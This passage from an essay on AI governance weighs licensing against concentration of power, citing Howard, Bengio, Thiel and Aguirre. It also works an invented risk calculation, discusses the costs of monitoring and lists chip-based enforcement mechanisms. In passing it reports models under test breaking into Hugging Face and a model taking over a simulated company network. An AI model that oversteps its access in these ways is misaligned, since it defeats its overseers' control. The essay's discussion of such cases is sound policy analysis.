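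Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, has the same worry but argues for the opposite policy. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal from researchers, many of them connected to OpenAI and Google, for safety standards and perhaps licences for frontier models. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Requiring that guarantee therefore forces developers to keep the model to themselves and sell only a narrow service, such as a chat window. The company's own staff can still retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it for anything.

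Howard thinks licensing would do the most damage if AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, which is the case meant to justify it. The gap between those inside the companies and everyone else could then destroy a society. If AI turns out to be only fairly important, he expects licensing to reduce competition somewhat, which society could tolerate.

### Testing the four premises

The best reason to doubt the first premise is that wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. Most people are not criminals, and Howard asks how much safer we would feel if the world's leading experts on computer security and biological weapons all had full use of the best models. But attackers need to succeed only once. If 100 million people had a model that made a mass attack feasible, and one in 10 million tried it, defenders would have to stop ten attempts. They might be able to stop ten cyberattacks,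 but probably not ten attacks with engineered pathogens, because defences against pathogens are slower. The premise is therefore most plausible for pathogens, though the evidence on whether current models help novices much is inconclusive.

Howard challenges the second premise by proposing that governments regulate how people use models and leave development alone. They would punish harmful uses, secure chemical laboratories and desktop DNA printers, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He admits that securing every DNA printer would be a big job, but says it would be much smaller than controlling the world's computers. These are good ideas with or without licensing. They are probably not enough, because the threat of prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die, and one careless supplier abroad can sell unsecured printers even if everyone else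 secures theirs.

Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to reconcile with this argument, since OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. He could reply that connecting a model to tools for a test counts as using it. But then rules on use would have to apply inside developers' laboratories, which is much of what he wanted to avoid.

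His point about theft is stronger. A trained model is a set of numbers, so anyone who steals it can copy it for almost nothing. If criminals and foreign spies get a restricted model by bribery or hacking, the public has lost access without becoming any safer. Even without theft, open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones, so restriction mostly delays wider access, and the length of the delay depends on security at a few companies.

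The third premise doesn't follow from licensing alone. Hundreds of thousands of people have pilot's licences, because many people can afford the training. Few companies build frontier models, mainly because the chips cost so much, so a licence might add little to the existing concentration. But it could make that concentration last, because under the scheme Howard criticises, a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as the current best. A government could let vetted hospitals and universities use restricted models, but this would add users, not owners, and an owner can usually withdraw access.

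The fourth premise is the most open to doubt, because a few holders should be easier to supervise than many. Inspectors can visit five companies but not five million laptops. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it, but that doesn't show whether many controllers are safer than a few.

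Howard replies that regulators depend on the companies for expertise. He quotes Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who imagines the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should set their own rules. AI companies may also be harder to regulate than nuclear power stations, because an AI company can use its own model to write better legal arguments than the inspector. Still, these are weaknesses of particular institutions, and legislators could pay for expert staff. The dilemma's fourth premise looks like the best one to reject.

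Bengio thinks authoritarian regimes are more likely to make unsafe decisions about AI, because nobody corrects their mistakes and they care most about keeping power. If he is right, a licensing system that entrenched a few rulers could eventually bring back the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio's remedy is a group of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded largely by governments, that would build AI to defend people against "rogue" systems. The labs would share their progress, and their rules would forbid them to use it for military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, its lab would have no lead over the others. If one lab lost control of a system, the others would have systems at least as capable to counter it.

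The plan deals well with the danger of a single national project, but less well with accountability inside each country. A balance between governments doesn't protect a dissident from her own government, as Amodei's list of threats shows. Bengio also wants much of the research kept secret, because an attacker who could read about a defence could design around it. That precaution is reasonable, but it would leave voters and most legislators with no explanation to judge.

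Bengio has kept both concerns since. In a statement that US Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, he describes concentrated power as a common risk factor behind AI's dangers to democracy and society. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that tries to build AI with no goals of its own. It began as one laboratory funded by philanthropy, but his plan needs several laboratories funded by governments.

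### Howard and Ball on regulating too early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology early on, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Howard mainly worries about acting too early, because a bad rule that makes money for somebody can take decades to remove. He cites a comparison with leaded petrol, which stayed on sale long after safer ways of preventing engine knock were possible. But the example also supports his opponents, since companies developed the alternatives only when legislators forced them to.

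Howard wrote in 2023 that "we have time", citing two forecasters who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1 per cent. That claim looks much less reliable now that a model has taken over an entire simulated company network. But his advice to keep options open doesn't depend on the forecast.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, made a related case against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Ball thought the bill would discourage open release. He also thought legislators were writing detailed duties for models that nobody had built yet, which developers would have to follow even if the legislators had guessed wrong. He does support some government action. In October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is much more worried about catastrophe, proposed that frontier developers disclose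 their models' capabilities and safety plans and that the law protect whistleblowers. Ball was milder about SB 53, which consists largely of such duties. His distrust of officials extends beyond safety regulators, and in 2026 he condemned the Defense Department's attempt to punish Anthropic.

Disclosure is a sensible first step because it gives legislators information without restricting who may build a model, and it is easy to repeal. But disclosure can't stop anything, so a government that waits for proof of a deadly capability before creating stronger powers may end up creating them during an emergency. Legislators write some of their worst laws in emergencies, which is a reason to agree on narrow powers beforehand.

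### Thiel's fear of a world government

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears that frightened people will accept a global tyranny. He describes this in religious terms, saying that the Antichrist, a deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world, would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety".

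In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel also makes a secular argument. To stop everyone from programming a dangerous AI, someone would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and only a government able to control the whole world could do that. Nothing would check such a government, because it would have no outside rival and nobody could move away from it. People would normally refuse to live under it, but they might agree if they thought the alternative was the end of the world. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but he thinks a society without growth would be more dangerous, because people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would turn to autocrats.

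Reason (2025) reports that Peter Thiel, in his later lectures, called the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". His 2026 First Things essay with Sam Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only among the dangers young people fear.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. He adds that the theory ends the debate, because nobody can discuss whether a rule is well designed with someone who considers its supporters servants of evil. USC Dornsife points out that Thiel, through Palantir, is a leading supplier of government surveillance. These are fair criticisms of Thiel, but his conclusion could be right even if he profits from it.

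In a theological reply, *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) rejects the claim that Christians need a political force, the *katechon*, to hold back an anti-Christian world government. He traces that idea to archaic religion rather than to Christianity. A secular reader can similarly conclude from the title that a state strong enough to hold back a world tyrant would need checks of its own.

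The best answer to Thiel is that a treaty doesn't require a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in most countries without an army or a police force, and in 2003 North Korea withdrew from the treaty that requires those inspections. Its withdrawal is good evidence that the system isn't a tyranny, though it also shows how such a system can fail.

Inspectors could for now monitor frontier training without watching every keystroke, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings. Howard doubts that this will last, because he thinks volunteers could train powerful models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. He quotes Shavit's own warning that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of this kind were about a thousand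 times smaller than frontier runs, but growing faster. Thiel's fear is therefore more reasonable about where controls could lead than about what they require today.

Thiel wants people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because believers assume everything will work out and neglect the details. By the same reasoning, a government negotiating an AI treaty should send some people who distrust central power.

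### An invented licensing calculation

Suppose that without licensing there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an AI catastrophe and a 0.5 per cent chance of entrenched rule, meaning a government or company that nobody can remove. Licensing would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent but raise the risk of entrenched rule to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented. If an event has the same chance *p* each year, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

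The ten-year risk of catastrophe falls from 18.3 to 9.6 per cent, or by about 8.7 points. The risk of entrenched rule rises from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent, or by about 4.7 points. Dividing 8.7 by 4.7 gives about 1.9, so licensing is worse only if entrenched rule is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a catastrophe. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Catastrophe risk falls by | Entrenched-rule risk rises by | Licensing is worse if entrenched rule is |
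|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.7 points | 4.7 points | More than 1.9 times as bad |
| Stolen models mean that the yearly catastrophe risk falls only to 1.5 per cent | 4.3 points | 4.7 points | More than 0.9 times as bad |
| Good checks mean that the yearly entrenched-rule risk rises only to 0.75 per cent | 8.7 points | 2.4 points | More than 3.7 times as bad |
| Licensing lasts 50 years | 24.1 points | 17.3 points | More than 1.4 times as bad |

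If Howard is right about theft, licensing does more harm than good even if the two outcomes are equally bad. If legislators can halve the extra risk of entrenched rule, licensing is clearly worthwhile unless entrenched rule is much worse than the other outcome. Disagreements about licensing may therefore be about how secure the labs are or how well courts work, which are easier to investigate than how bad tyranny would be.

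The sum leaves out several things. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or the death of everyone, and entrenched rule could last 20 years or a thousand, so no single ratio covers all the cases. The sum treats the two risks as independent, but a catastrophe could give a ruler an excuse to take power, and a secure ruler could be careless about safety. It uses constant yearly rates, but defenders might use the first few years to prepare, after which licensing would matter less. It also doesn't count the medicines researchers might have found with a model they weren't allowed to use, or the loss of human capacities.

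### The power to define human nature

According to the neutrality objection, even an honest government shouldn't choose among ways of life. A separate worry is what a dishonest government could do with the same powers. Officials who protect human nature need a definition of a healthy person or relationship and inspectors to apply it. A ministry might define "unhealthy attachment" to limit companion apps for teenagers. Ten years later, a new government could decide that devotion to a banned church is also an unhealthy attachment. It would already have the inspectors, and perhaps access to the chat records.

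Governments have abused definitions of health before. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a wish to reform society, and the authorities confined them in hospitals. One was Pyotr Grigorenko, a general who had campaigned for the Crimean Tatars. American psychiatrists examined him after he left the country and found no mental illness.

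But if the state does nothing, companies define healthy relationships instead. A developer with hundreds of millions of users decides how affectionate its chatbot is and whether it tells a lonely man to phone his sister, and voters can't dismiss its managers. A legislature can reduce both dangers by preferring rules that require little judgement. An official who checks whether an exit button works has much less power to abuse than one who decides whether a friendship is real. When someone must judge what is good for people, a medical association that can only publish advice is safer than a ministry that can punish.

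### Monitoring and personal independence

Safety monitoring can reduce people's independence even if nobody misuses the records. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth or more after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Other changes in the news may explain part of the fall. But if fear of surveillance caused it, people avoided legal reading material even though nobody had threatened them. Someone who avoids asking a chatbot about his government's crimes because a filter might flag him has also lost some of the independence that Raz's account of autonomy requires.

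Because attackers are rare, monitoring conversations also flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot and 30 of them are planning a mass attack. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 27 planners and about 300,000 innocent people. Roughly one flagged user in 11,000 would be dangerous. The company would have to read many private conversations or report many harmless people to the police.

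Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes an extreme version of this idea, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officers can intervene before anyone builds a terrible weapon. He doesn't recommend it outright, and he warns that merely creating a means of "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk. But he thinks some future technology might leave no other way to survive.

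Other kinds of monitoring intrude much less. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre learns nothing about people's private lives, and a DNA supplier that screens orders sees only what its customers want to buy. These methods are less useful against a lone criminal who uses a model that is already on sale, so some monitoring of conversations may still be necessary. Rules can limit the harm from that monitoring, such as requiring companies to delete unflagged conversations quickly and letting police use flagged ones only against the most serious crimes.

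### Separate bodies, expiry dates and limits on governments

A legislature could make a different body responsible for each danger. A safety regulator would decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, a competition authority would decide whether its owner has too much of the market, and neither could use the other's powers. The safety regulator would then find it harder to refuse a smaller company a licence as a favour to a larger one. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for a similar reason, because the agency had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

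Dividing oversight among separate bodies protects people poorly if one president can dismiss the heads of all of them. It also doesn't settle which body prevails when they disagree. If the competition authority wants a company to share its model with rivals and the safety regulator forbids it, a court could decide, provided both bodies have to publish their reasons.

Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency, a separate problem that expiry dates address. Reason compares Thiel's warning to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argues that the American government grew in each crisis and never fully shrank back afterwards. An expiry date forces supporters of a power to make their case again, but it is a weak safeguard if renewal is routine. Congress set parts of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005 but kept renewing them, and the last of these lapsed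 in 2020. Under South Africa's stricter constitution, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the members.

This approach fits AI only in part. A model that can design a pathogen will still be dangerous when the law expires, so a fixed end date could remove a protection people need. It makes more sense to put an expiry date on the most discretionary powers, such as an official's power to suspend a model without going to court, and leave the basic testing rules in place. An expiry date also can't undo the law's earlier effects. If licensing keeps out rivals for five years, the favoured companies will keep the customers and data they gained.

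A third approach is to apply the limits to governments as well as companies. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, which has an army and police. The Chemical Weapons Convention does better because it requires member states to give up their own chemical weapons as well as stop private people from making them. O'Keefe's scheme for Congress would do something similar for certain government uses of AI. Limits are harder to enforce against governments than against companies, because a government can classify the evidence and often controls the prosecutors. But if an official orders subordinates to break a clear prohibition, they have a lawful reason to refuse.

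In June 2026 Howard suggested a comparable rule for AI companies, in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. Under this rule, a lab that has the best model and says it wants progress to slow should bar itself from using that model for frontier research, and let everyone else use it. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse. The rule is a good test of a lab's sincerity and would prevent the lab from using a call for caution to increase its lead. It probably wouldn't slow progress for long, because rivals could use the model to build a better one, and it wouldn't address misuse. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would rather make the research as open as possible.

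### Aguirre's proposal that nobody build the most dangerous systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejects the third premise because if nobody builds the most dangerous systems, no small group will control them. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should prohibit some developments, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, and manage powerful general systems. The prohibition has to be international, since a developer can avoid a national one by moving, and its definition of what is banned has to leave little room for argument.

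He would enforce it through chips. Software crosses borders easily, but advanced AI chips are scarce and very hard to make, and manufacturers could build in security features like those that let a phone refuse unapproved software. A "governor", Aguirre's word for whoever oversees the chips, could then do several things:

- make a chip behave differently, or stop working, depending on where it is;
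- let it connect only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster;
- allow a fixed amount of computing at a time, after which the user needs new permission;
- limit how fast a model can run.

The fourth premise also applies to the governor, who would be powerful too. If every AI system needed fresh permission each day, whoever gave it could switch off a hospital's system or an opposition party's. This power is less dangerous than owning a superintelligence, since an official can't use an off-switch to design weapons or run an army. Some features give the governor much less power than others. A fixed limit on cluster size would need little attention once in place, while repeated permission gives the governor continuing control over every user. If the governor needs a switch, the chips could require approval from several countries before it works.

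Aguirre suggests a limit of 10^27 computing operations for training a model, ten times the threshold at which California's law applies to a developer. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so somebody would have to lower the limit over time, and each reduction would restrict more people.

Persuasion argues that countries could monitor a ban because Western countries and similar democracies control the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. That makes enforcement easier, but it also gives those countries power over everyone else's computing and gives China a strong reason to make its own chips. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as some precedent for checking compliance, but the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet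 Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it.

A ban also needs a way to deal with a country that refuses inspection and builds anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy an unauthorised data centre by airstrike, and Howard treats this as the sort of enforcement that serious control of AI development requires. Governments could first try other measures, such as refusing to sell the country chips or spare parts. Those measures would become much less effective once the country could make enough of its own chips, and the other governments would then have to decide whether to attack it.
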